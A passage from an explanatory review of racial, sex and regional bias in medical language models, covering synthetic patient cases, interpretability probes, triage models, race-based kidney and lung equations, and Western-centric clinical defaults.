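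Later models have done no better on this test. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two 2025 models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They generated 36,000 cases across 18 conditions and specified a US population. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and in 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. In the median condition, o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by 44 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study, so the comparison is approximate.

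Telling a model to use the right proportions doesn't solve the problem. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, instructed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to follow real epidemiological distributions and avoid stereotypes. The outputs of all five still differed significantly from the true racial distribution for all ten diseases. The test is partly unfair, because a model that writes one case at a time has no access to its earlier cases, so it would have to pick each patient's race at random with the right odds.

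Whether a model overstates the share of men or women depends on the disease. For *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (2025), Krieger, Hameed and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4 overstated the share of men in 14 of 15 conditions, by 30 percentage points on average. The newer GPT-4o overstated it in 11, by 19 points, and overstated the share of women in the other four.

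Models also write skewed cases about patients outside the United States. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, reports that they overrepresented male, Han, highly educated and well-paid patients. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2025) reports that two OpenAI models left out very young and older people when prompted to generate British patients.

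| Condition | Model | Group | Share of generated cases | Share of real patients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | GPT-4 | Women | 97% | 66% | Ahsan and colleagues, citing Zack and colleagues |
| Multiple sclerosis | GPT-4 | Women | 96% | 76% | Ahsan and colleagues, citing Zack and colleagues |
| Heart failure | GPT-4 | Men | 90% | 50% | Krieger and colleagues |
| Heart attack | GPT-4o | Men | 93% | 61% | Krieger and colleagues |
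| High blood pressure (China) | Ernie | Men | 79% | 42% | *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* |
| Sarcoidosis | OLMo-7B | Black patients | 69% | 38% | Ahsan and colleagues |
| Hepatitis B | OLMo-7B | Asian patients | 74% | 21% | Ahsan and colleagues |

These errors directly harm teaching materials if lecturers use models to write cases for medical students. In a hundred generated cases of heart failure, about ten patients will be women. The link to patient care is weaker. A model that writes every rheumatoid arthritis case about a woman may still diagnose the disease correctly in a man when given his symptoms, and the test doesn't measure this.

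### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also look for a patient's sex or race in a model's internal calculations. A model passes each token of text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for that token. In activation patching, researchers copy some of these numbers from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes.

Ahsan and colleagues used OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model that wrote about women in 94% of its multiple sclerosis cases. They first ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and saved the activations for the word "Male" at every layer. Next they gave the model a prompt asking for a case of multiple sclerosis, and replaced the activations of one token at one layer with the saved ones. They then measured how much the probability that the model would write "Male" had changed, using a rewrite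 score:

(p* − p) / (1 − p),

where p is the probability before the change and p* the probability after it. If patching raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.47/0.94, or 0.5, which means that patching has closed half of the gap to certainty. They repeated this for each token and layer, for six diseases in which the model wrote about too many women.

The highest scores were at layer 18, on the last part of the disease's name, so the activations for "multiple sclerosis" already carry information about the patient's sex. Copying the "Male" activations there had little effect at their original strength, but doubling them made every generated patient a man. In one example, "Ms. Sarah Johnson" became "Mr. John Smith" with most of the same medical history. Activations taken from the words "prostate cancer" also worked, and they changed "she" to "he" in sentences about nurses and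 secretaries. The model therefore seems to use the same general representation of maleness in medical and nonmedical text.

The model's representation of race was spread across more layers than its representation of sex. Patching affected the representation of race at an early layer and at several middle ones, but no single layer had as strong an effect as layer 18 had on sex. Patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better, though still not perfectly.

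The same numbers affect clinical judgements. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, removed all signs of sex, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often when they patched in "female" than when they patched in "male". With "Black" instead of "White", the difference was about 8 points, although it varied a lot with the wording of the question. These differences may not all be bias, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women.

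In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activations of two of Google's Gemma 2 models into thousands of separate features. The feature that best predicted whether a hospital patient was Black responded to the words "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and prison. When the researchers turned this feature up, the share of patients whom the models labelled as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up the equivalent feature for White patients made little difference.

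The models also had to explain each answer, and none of the explanations mentioned race, so a doctor who checked the reasoning would have found nothing suspicious. But patching and similar methods can push a model's activations well beyond what any real note would produce, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to the model's behavior in ordinary use. These methods show that a model contains an association and can act on it, but they can't identify the text it came from.

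### Training on past decisions

The clearest evidence that models inherit bias comes from those trained to copy clinicians' decisions, because researchers have the training records and can change them. In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on real emergency department records, then changed the patient's sex in the notes. The models rated identical clinical conditions as less severe when the patient was female than when the patient was male. The gap was larger when the triage nurse was a woman or the patient reported more pain, and smaller when the nurse had more experience.

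Their follow-up, *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), found that a patient's sex had a small effect on the predicted triage rating. They fine-tuned a model on records from Bordeaux University Hospital until it agreed with the nurses' ratings about as well as triage staff agree with one another. A second model then rewrote the notes of 72,444 patients to swap each patient's sex. When men's notes were rewritten to describe women, the predicted rating became less urgent in 4.9% of cases and more urgent in 3.6%. Across swaps in both directions, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent rating. With a model fine-tuned on American records, the figure was 2.2 points.

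Guerra-Adames and colleagues then tested where the gap came from. They trained another model from scratch on the Bordeaux records, without any general pretraining, and found a broadly similar gap, although one of their two measures was smaller and barely distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the triage records were the main source. They also retrained the American model on records with every sign of sex removed. The average difference between its ratings of men and women fell from 0.033 of a triage level to almost nothing, and its accuracy did not fall.

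The gap doesn't by itself show that the nurses were biased. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that men being sicker on average can't explain it, because they compare two versions of the same note. This is only partly right, since the model learned from real patients how much weight to give to sex. If women tended to be less ill than men with the same written note, in ways the nurse could see but didn't record, a model that predicted triage perfectly would still rate the two versions differently. The researchers describe the work as a way to generate hypotheses, and the average difference in Bordeaux was only about a hundredth of a level on a five-level scale.

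Models that haven't been fine-tuned on triage decisions don't all show the same gender bias. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of five general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3.1 clearly tended to rate women as less urgent, Gemini 3 Flash did so more weakly, and another model showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. The models would probably agree more if they had all absorbed the same bias from the same medical culture.

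A model can also learn a bias because its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The program, which was not a language model, based each patient's risk score on how much their care was predicted to cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But US health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, because Black patients have less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

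According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The program's bias came from the costs it was trying to predict. It didn't use race as an input. A language model could become biased in the same way. If a hospital fine-tuned one to predict which patients doctors refer to a specialist, the model would learn who gets referred, even when that differs from who needs a referral.

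### Why outputs exaggerate

Inheritance can't fully explain skewed outputs, because how often something appears in the text predicts the outputs only loosely. Hansen and colleagues compared their counts from the text with GPT-4's invented patients and with real disease rates. The corpus slightly overstated the link between Black patients and high blood pressure, and GPT-4 overstated it enormously. For Hispanic patients and tuberculosis, the text understated the link but GPT-4 overstated it, which could not have happened if GPT-4 had simply copied the frequencies in the text.

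Unreliable counts could explain odd results about individual diseases. The search counted some colour words as mentions of race, and RedPajama is only a stand-in for GPT-4's training corpus, which OpenAI has not published. Unreliable counts are less likely to explain the general tendency to exaggerate, because researchers also find it when they compare model outputs directly with data from real patients.

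*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) compared ClinicalBERT, an older model, with hospital notes from its own training data, which avoided the problem of the unknown corpus. In 21 of 32 significant results, the model's associations were the opposite of those in the notes. The word "refused", for example, was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan concludes that the model mostly created its biases instead of inheriting them.

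This conclusion goes too far. If the model and the notes were unrelated, about 16 of the 32 results would point in opposite directions, and 21 or more would do so about one time in eighteen. Soetan also didn't examine the general text that ClinicalBERT learned from before it was trained on hospital notes. Most importantly, the patient's race rarely appears in the notes, so a model can't easily learn from them how doctors write about Black patients. Soetan took race from the hospital's admission data, but Ahsan and Wallace found it in only 4.3% of the discharge summaries they sampled from the same database.

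A better explanation is that a model can learn more from a few explicit statements than from thousands of passing mentions. Hansen and colleagues suggest that models may learn strong associations from a small part of the text, or connect race to illness indirectly, through something such as poverty. Medical writing is full of sentences saying that a disease is "more common in" some group. Docking and colleagues read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's chains of reasoning and found that it chose a patient's race or sex by recalling such statements, without any numbers.

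Such statements compare rates but are easy to mistake for statements about who most of the patients are. The United States has nearly five times as many White people as Black people, so if a disease is three times as common among Black people, there will still be about 58 White patients for every 36 Black patients. A model that takes "three times as common" to mean "the patient is probably Black" will be wrong in most cases. This mistake would explain why models so often overstate the share of Black patients, and perhaps also GPT-4's results for tuberculosis, which is more common among Hispanic Americans than among White Americans. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 made 90% of heart failure patients men, since men and women are about equally represented among real patients. That seems more likely to come from the old image of heart disease as a man's illness.

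The task also encourages models to exaggerate sex differences. Someone who asks for one case of rheumatoid arthritis probably wants a typical patient, and the typical patient is a woman. A model that always gives the most typical answer will describe a woman every time, even if everything it has learned about the disease is correct. Docking and colleagues also raise this possibility.

Developers' settings can push in the same direction, but not far enough. Most models have a "temperature" setting that controls how random their choices are, and a low temperature favours the likelier option. If the model's own odds of writing about a woman are p, the odds at temperature T are

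[p / (1 − p)]^(1/T).

If the model had learned the correct share of 66%, and a single word determined the patient's sex, it would write about women in 72% of cases at a temperature of 0.7, the setting used by Krieger and colleagues and several other teams. Reaching 97% would require a temperature of about 0.2, so most of the exaggeration must already be in the model's probabilities.

Alignment training may cause the exaggeration, since it tends to make a model's answers less varied. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) attributes exaggerated outputs to both this loss of variety and the completion of stereotypes, rather than to knowledge of how common diseases are. Researchers could test the role of alignment training by giving a model the same prompts before and after it. Cross-Care made a similar comparison and found that alignment shifted the associations,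 but it measured their order rather than how extreme they were.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the model exaggerates because it treats every request as a request for a typical patient, the exaggeration may do little harm when the model has a real patient's details, and better instructions might fix it. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of teaching cases, describes an attempt where prompting changed the ethnic mix without making it accurate. If the model has instead learned a false picture of who gets sick, the error could also affect its diagnoses, and developers would have to correct it in training.

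Outside researchers can't determine whether skewed text causes skewed outputs in the models that doctors and patients use most, because the leading laboratories don't disclose their corpora. Jia and colleagues had to list the training text of both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 as unknown, even though anyone can download Llama 3 itself. Without the text, researchers can't measure what it contains or compare the model with one trained on an altered version. They can only study small open models and hope that the large ones work the same way, which is doubtful given that the larger models in Cross-Care followed their corpus less closely. The companies have the text and could run these experiments themselves, at very little cost, by training a few small models on altered versions of it.

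## When a patient's race should change a recommendation

Some racial differences in medical writing are deliberate. For decades, medical societies told doctors to interpret the same test result differently in Black patients, and a language model could learn those rules from its training data. Other differences are medically sound, because some diseases and drug reactions are more common in people whose ancestors came from particular places. A difference between groups is bias only if the patients' clinical needs don't justify it, so someone has to determine which differences are justified.

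### Race, ancestry, genes and circumstances

*Race-based medicine* means using race as if it were a biological cause when diagnosing, measuring or treating. Race is a social category. An American hospital records a patient as Black because the patient or a clerk ticked that box, and the same box covers people with roots in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Haiti. Ancestry is where a person's forebears lived, which affects the gene variants they are likely to carry. A genetic test shows whether they carry a particular variant. Poor housing, lack of insurance and other social circumstances also make people ill, and these often differ by race because societies have treated racial groups differently.

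A doctor might test a Black child for lead poisoning because it is more common among Black children. If the doctor instead asks how old each child's home is and whether the paint is peeling, the decision depends on the child's circumstances rather than race, and the doctor will also identify White children at risk because they live in old houses.

At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to a count cited in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026). But KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have moved away from such tools.

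### The kidney equation

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate, which is how much fluid they filter from the blood each minute. It is hard to measure, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the standard equation from 2009, the estimate (eGFR) was

eGFR = (a value based on creatinine, age and sex) × 1.159 if the patient is Black.

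The race term in eGFR calculations dates to a 1999 equation. Its developers justified the term by saying that Black people have more muscle on average, a claim that *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls a misconception without evidence.

The multiplier mattered most near a threshold. In the United States, people with failing kidneys can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. A White patient whose eGFR was 18 before any adjustment for race could have started building up time. A Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result could not have, because the laboratory would have multiplied 18 by 1.159 and reported about 21. The Black patient's unadjusted eGFR would have had to fall to 17.3 before the reported figure reached 20. If both patients' eGFR fell by 3 points a year (an invented rate), the Black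 patient would have qualified about eleven months later than the White patient.

In 2021, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. According to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based estimates on 27 July 2022. From 5 January 2023, the network also required hospitals to search their waiting lists for Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed, and to request credit for their lost time.

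The waiting-time credit helped Black patients get transplants. HealthDay (2026) summarises a study by Khazanchi and colleagues of 181,314 transplant candidates, of whom 21,119 had received credit by June 2025. The median credit was 1.7 years, and the average wait in the country is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, with no significant change among other candidates. Rates then fell slowly and at the same pace in both groups, so the decline doesn't suggest that the benefit to Black patients was wearing off.

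Not everyone got the credit. A candidate needs an old laboratory result to prove that the race term made the difference. Hospitals have applied the policy inconsistently, according to Boston Medical Center, where some of the study's researchers work. The policy also does not help people who never reached the waiting list. According to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*, the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing is trying to have a proposed class action dismissed, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores.

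The new equation isn't clearly more accurate for everyone. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that it slightly underestimates kidney function in Black people and overestimates it in others. But *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* found that it was the least biased of three equations for both Black and White patients at a county hospital with many Black patients. An underestimate gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead doctors to give too little chemotherapy. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes simulations for 340 Black cancer patients in which removing the race term changed the advice on dose or eligibility for up to 18% of them, depending on the drug. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found that removing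 it had very little effect for diabetes drugs.

Measuring cystatin C, a protein in blood, would make much of this argument unnecessary because it gives an estimate of kidney function that doesn't need a term for race. European laboratory specialists recommend using cystatin C more.

### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out. Doctors compare the result with the amount they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Under equations published in 2012, they expected less from Black patients. Suppose a Black patient blows out 2.9 litres in one second, and the doctor investigates anything below 80% of the expected value. If the race-specific equation gives 3.4 litres as normal, the patient is at 85% and goes home. If an equation for everybody gives 3.7 litres, the patient is at 78% and gets more tests. (The volumes are invented.)

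A single lung function equation for all patients was published in 2022. It averages four racial groups with equal weight, and the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society now recommend it. The best argument for the change comes from studies of deaths. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe research in which Black and White people with the same lung capacity had the same risk of dying, so judging Black patients by a lower standard hid real danger.

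Other evidence for the change is weaker than it looks. Several teams showed that the averaged equation predicts patients' outcomes about as well as the race-specific one. Adibi and Sadatsafavi ran the same kind of test on a deliberately unrealistic equation that assigns everyone the same expected lung volume, whatever their age or height. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79 for predicting death within ten years, compared with 0.64 for the averaged equation and 0.60 for the race-specific one. Older people have less lung capacity and die sooner, so an equation that ignores age will predict death well but be useless for diagnosis.

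Lung-function equations that leave out race still make assumptions about it. Black Americans have lower lung volumes on average, and nobody knows exactly how much of the gap comes from dirty air, hazardous jobs and other harmful exposures. The race-specific equation treats the whole gap as normal. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that the averaged equation, which leaves out race, gives the results one would expect if 62% of the gap came from such exposures. An earlier study by their team estimated the actual share at about 26%.

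The change also affects healthy people. Some employers use spirometry to decide who is fit for jobs such as firefighting, and a Black applicant who passed under the old equation may fail under the new one. So although the race adjustment could cause a sick patient's disease to be missed, it could also help a healthy person get a job. American regulators required the adjustment in cotton mills in 1978 to protect Black job applicants from being turned away.

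### What language models do with the old equations

In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude) nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. All four gave some race-based answers. Both OpenAI models included race when calculating kidney function even when the question didn't mention it, and their answers sometimes repeated the old claim that Black people have more muscle. The models adjusted lung capacity for race only when asked about a Black patient. The same question often got a sound answer in one run and a race-based answer in the next.

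Much of this was outdated medicine that the models had learned correctly. The American Thoracic Society published its statement against race-specific lung equations in April 2023, a month before the tests began. The kidney societies had changed their advice in 2021, after more than two decades of papers that used race. A model that learns what most of its training text says will be slow to pick up these changes. But this delay doesn't explain the models' false statements about skin thickness.

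Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or White), and asked three models for each patient's eGFR. They then fitted each model's answers to an equation of the same form as the official eGFR equation, which showed how much the model multiplied the estimate for Black patients.

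| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | Black patient's eGFR when an otherwise identical White patient's is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |
| 2021 equation | none | 18.0 |

GPT-4's race multiplier was very close to the abandoned one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was higher, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost none, so a model can learn about the old equation without applying it. Han and colleagues told the models to reply with only a number, so the test measured their guesses, not how they would answer if they could write out the formula. The guesses were poor for patients of every race, and GPT-4's average estimate was about 20% higher than the 2021 equation's, more than its race multiplier can explain.

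These models date from 2023 and 2024. No one seems to have published a test of 2025 or 2026 models on the kidney and lung questions, even though people often cite the 2023 results. The nearest evidence concerns a different task, diagnosis. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's diagnostic accuracy when it worked from text, and small ones in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 108 comparisons, about five would reach significance by chance. A model that diagnoses equally well in every group can still recommend an obsolete equation.

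Current models can probably apply the 2021 equation, and hospital laboratories usually calculate the eGFR anyway. Old records may be the bigger problem. A Black patient's file might contain an eGFR of 21 from 2020 and 18 from 2024, with no note that the laboratory changed equations in between. A model that summarises the file could wrongly report a decline in kidney function.

### Should a recommendation ever vary with race?

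After the kidney and lung equations, it is tempting to conclude that race should never affect a recommendation. Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

1. Race is a social category, not a biological one.
2. A recommendation should depend only on facts that bear on the patient's health.
3. When race is linked to such a fact, doctors can find out the fact itself.
4. So two patients who differ only in race should get the same recommendation.

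Most doctors would accept that race is a social category, but social categories can still carry medical information, just as a postcode can predict asthma. Almost everyone would agree that recommendations should depend on facts that bear on health. Whether race should change a recommendation therefore depends on whether doctors can find out the fact for which race is a proxy, and this varies from one decision to the next.

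Race helps a doctor decide how strongly to suspect sickle cell disease in an adult with unexplained attacks of pain and no test result. It shouldn't override a blood test, which shows whether the patient has the disease. Every American state now tests all newborns. The gene variant behind the disease became common where malaria was common, because people with one copy are partly protected against malaria. Those places include much of Africa, but also parts of India, the Middle East and the Mediterranean. A model that suggests sickle cell disease only when a patient is Black could therefore miss it in someone whose family comes from Sicily.

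In rare cases, the epilepsy drug carbamazepine causes a reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away, which can be fatal. The risk is far higher in people with a gene variant called HLA-B\*15:02, and the FDA tells doctors to test patients from populations where the variant is common before prescribing the drug. If one person in 12 carries it, doctors need about 12 tests to find each carrier, compared with 5,000 if one in 5,000 does (both figures are invented). Ancestry is therefore a sensible guide to whom to test first. Race is a much worse guide, because the variant is common in Thailand but rare in Japan, and an American form may list patients of either ancestry as "Asian". Once doctors have the test result, ancestry no longer matters, and carriers should normally get a different drug. If the test becomes cheap enough to give to everyone, doctors won't need ancestry to decide whom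 to test.

For high blood pressure, guidelines in the United States and Britain have long recommended against starting most Black patients on an ACE inhibitor alone, and in favour of a calcium channel blocker or, in the US, a diuretic. In ALLHAT, a large American trial that supports this advice, Black patients who took an ACE inhibitor had about 40% more strokes than those who took a diuretic, while other patients had about the same number on either drug. No one has yet identified a cause of this difference that doctors could measure in advance, so race provides information here that nothing else replaces.

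Race is weak evidence of how any one patient will respond to a blood pressure drug. Many Black patients do well on ACE inhibitors, and blood pressure readings show within weeks whether the drug is working. Patients with certain kinds of kidney disease need an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug whatever their race, and a model that put race ahead of kidney disease would harm them. Doctors could also avoid relying on race by starting most patients on a diuretic or a calcium channel blocker, which work well in every racial group.

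Race matters in sarcoidosis before anyone has ordered a test, because the disease is roughly three times as common among Black Americans as among White Americans. No simple blood test can confirm it, and doctors often need a biopsy, so they have to decide from uncertain signs, such as a cough and swollen lymph nodes, whether to look for it.

### What a threefold difference does to a decision

Bayes' theorem shows how much the difference in prevalence should matter. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p):

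odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

A finding's likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is in people with the disease than in people without it. If the risk of a disease is 0.05% for White patients and 0.15% for Black patients, a scan finding with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises a White patient's odds from about 0.0005 to 0.01, a probability of about 1%. It raises a Black patient's odds from about 0.0015 to 0.03, or about 3%. The table shows the effect of a second, independent finding that is just as strong. It also includes a model that has learned a stereotype and treats the disease as almost unknown in White patients.

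| | Before any finding | After one finding | After two findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patient, true risk | 0.05% | 1.0% | 17% |
| Black patient, true risk | 0.15% | 2.9% | 38% |
| White patient, according to the stereotype | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

If a chest X-ray is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.5%, both patients should get one after the first finding. If a biopsy is worthwhile above 10%, both should have one only after the second finding. The threefold difference is real, but it doesn't change any of these decisions.

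It does change a decision whose threshold falls between 1% and 3%. The threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are:

threshold = harm of an unnecessary test / (harm of an unnecessary test + harm of a missed case).

If missing a case is 49 times as bad as testing a healthy person, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%, and applying it strictly means testing the Black patient but not the White one. But strictness gains little this close to the threshold. Testing the White patient too does, on average, about half as much harm as one unnecessary test. A hospital might reasonably accept that harm in exchange for a simpler rule that treats everyone alike.

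The stereotype does far more damage. After two findings, the White patient has a one in six chance of having the disease, but the model estimates one in 250 and recommends no biopsy. It therefore matters whether models that generate stereotyped patients also apply those stereotypes when diagnosing real ones. A model that correctly learned that the disease is three times as common in Black people would rarely need to treat the two patients differently, but one that learned it as "a disease of Black people" would miss it in nearly everyone else.

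### Race-blind and race-conscious medicine

People who want race removed from clinical tools think including it was a mistake. The California Health Care Foundation describes race as "improperly embedded as a biological variable" and warns that AI could spread the resulting bias. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the American Medical Association has called for an end to the misuse of race in clinical algorithms. A race-blind rule is also easy to state and check, which matters when hospitals buy software whose workings they can't inspect.

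The strongest argument against a strict race-blind rule is that removing race from a formula doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Removing the multiplier in 2022 did not restore the years of waiting time that Black patients had already lost. The waiting-time credit did, and eligibility for it depended explicitly on race. A candidate must be registered as Black or African American and have a record of an eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term (OPTN, 2025). The network could not have given this credit under a strict race-blind rule. Removing race can also make a tool less accurate for the people it is meant to protect. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that two medical societies kept race in their calculators, for chest surgery and for fractures caused by osteoporosis, because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved groups.

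Supporters of race-conscious medicine also reject the idea that race is biological. The Digital Medicine Society, which advises hospitals on replacing race-based algorithms, calls for "a race-conscious approach that uses only the most relevant, evidence-based factors" instead of broad racial categories. In this view, race matters because of how society treats people, so doctors should consider it when they look for harmful exposures, check whether a tool works equally well for everyone, or compensate people whom an old tool harmed.

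Most patients seem comfortable with at least some use of race. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and colleagues, 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity in a clinical calculator, rising to 87.9% if their doctor explained the reason. Only 12.8% thought race should never be used in clinical decisions. Replacing race with a postcode was less popular, at 47.1%.

The best reply to the race-conscious position is that racial categories are crude and that people easily slip from treating race as a social marker to treating it as biology. In the same survey, between 22.1% and 42.9% of respondents, depending on the algorithm, didn't see themselves in the categories offered. The problem is worse with a language model because nobody has written down what "Black" means inside it. A committee wrote the transplant credit for a single purpose and published its conditions,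 so anyone can read them and object. Ahsan and Wallace had to examine the internals of two models to find the association of "Black" with cocaine use and gunshot wounds, which the models' explanations did not reveal.

A reasonable compromise is to let a model's recommendation vary with race or ancestry only if the output includes the specific fact about the patient that race is a proxy for. That fact may not be the real reason for the recommendation, but a doctor can at least check whether it is true of the patient. For carbamazepine, the doctor can order a test for the relevant gene variant. The old kidney equation used race as a proxy for extra muscle, which a doctor could have checked by examining the patient.

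## Western practice as the default, and care in other settings and languages

The right recommendation often depends on where a patient lives. Malaria is common in western Kenya and almost unknown in Ohio, and a village clinic may not have a drug that every American pharmacy stocks. But people who ask a health question often don't say where they are, so the model has to assume a setting. The *Western-centric default* is to assume the diseases, guidelines and resources of rich Western countries.

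The Western default has four parts: which diseases the model ranks as likely, which guideline it follows, which drugs and tests it treats as available, and which customs and costs it assumes for the patient. A model can get one part right and another wrong, for example by suggesting malaria and then recommending a blood test that the nearest laboratory can't run.

### One child, two clinics

Suppose a two-year-old has had a fever for three days and is breathing 48 times a minute. In the United States, a doctor would mainly suspect a virus, check the child's oxygen, perhaps test for influenza or covid-19, and order an X-ray if the child seemed seriously ill. American guidelines don't recommend routine antibiotics for preschool children with mild pneumonia, because viruses cause most cases at that age. The doctor wouldn't test for malaria unless the family had travelled.

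The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote its guidance on childhood illness for clinics that may have no X-ray machine or laboratory. The health worker first looks for danger signs, such as convulsions, unusual sleepiness or an inability to drink, then counts the child's breaths for a full minute. In children aged 12 months up to 5 years, 40 or more is fast breathing, which the guidance treats as pneumonia, so the child gets amoxicillin. Where malaria is common, the child also gets a finger-prick malaria test and, if it is positive, a malaria drug. Some children need both treatments. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), who tested language models on fever cases from Nigeria in *IyàwóBench*, point out that malaria, pneumonia, typhoid, meningitis and sepsis look alike in their early stages.

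| Part of the default | Clinic in the United States | Rural clinic where malaria is common |
|---|---|---|
| Likely diseases | A virus; malaria only after travel | Malaria, pneumonia or both |
| Guideline | No routine antibiotics if the illness is mild | Amoxicillin for fast breathing; a malaria drug if the test is positive |
| Drugs and tests | Oximeter, virus tests, X-ray | A timer, a finger-prick test, tablets |
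| Customs and costs | Insurance; a car journey to the emergency room | Cash for transport; a hospital that may be hours away |

Using the wrong column is more dangerous for a family in western Kenya than for one in Ohio. Under the WHO guidance, the Ohio family would get an unnecessary malaria test and perhaps an unnecessary antibiotic. If the Kenyan family followed the American advice, they might give fluids and wait, and untreated malaria can kill a small child within days.

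The fact that most of a model's users live in rich countries does not alone justify giving the American answer. As an invented example, suppose that one in twenty questions about a feverish small child comes from a place where 30% of such children have malaria, and that none of the other children have it. Then 1.5% of all the children have malaria. By the threshold formula in the previous section, testing every child would be worthwhile if missing a case were more than about 66 times as bad as an unnecessary finger-prick. Instead of recommending a test for everyone, the model can ask where the child lives, or add a sentence telling parents in malaria areas to get a test the same day.

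### Knowledge a model lacks and knowledge it doesn't use

A model that gives the American answer to a Kenyan parent may not know the Kenyan one. Or it may know the Kenyan answer perfectly well but give it only when someone mentions Kenya. Researchers can separate these failures by asking the same questions twice, once with the country named and once with only a hint, such as a price in shillings. If the model gets a share N right when the country is named and a share H right with the hint, its errors with the hint divide into two parts:

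1 − H = (1 − N) + (N − H).

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly when the country is named (N) and 65% when it is only hinted at (H), it gets 35% of the hinted questions wrong. Of those 35 percentage points, 10 come from knowledge the model lacks and 25 from knowledge it has but doesn't use. A developer needs better training data or local documents to fill in the missing knowledge, while a user can get the model to use what it knows by naming the country. When a question gives no hint of the country, there is often no single right answer, and a good model would ask which country the question is about.

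The clearest evidence of unused knowledge comes from a study of attitudes rather than medical facts. *Implicit bias in digital health* (Gao, Feng and Jahng, 2025) compared the answers of two American models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3) with those in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. The researchers put 42 of the survey's questions to each model 100 times, without describing any respondent. One question asked whether the government should spend more on health or cut taxes.

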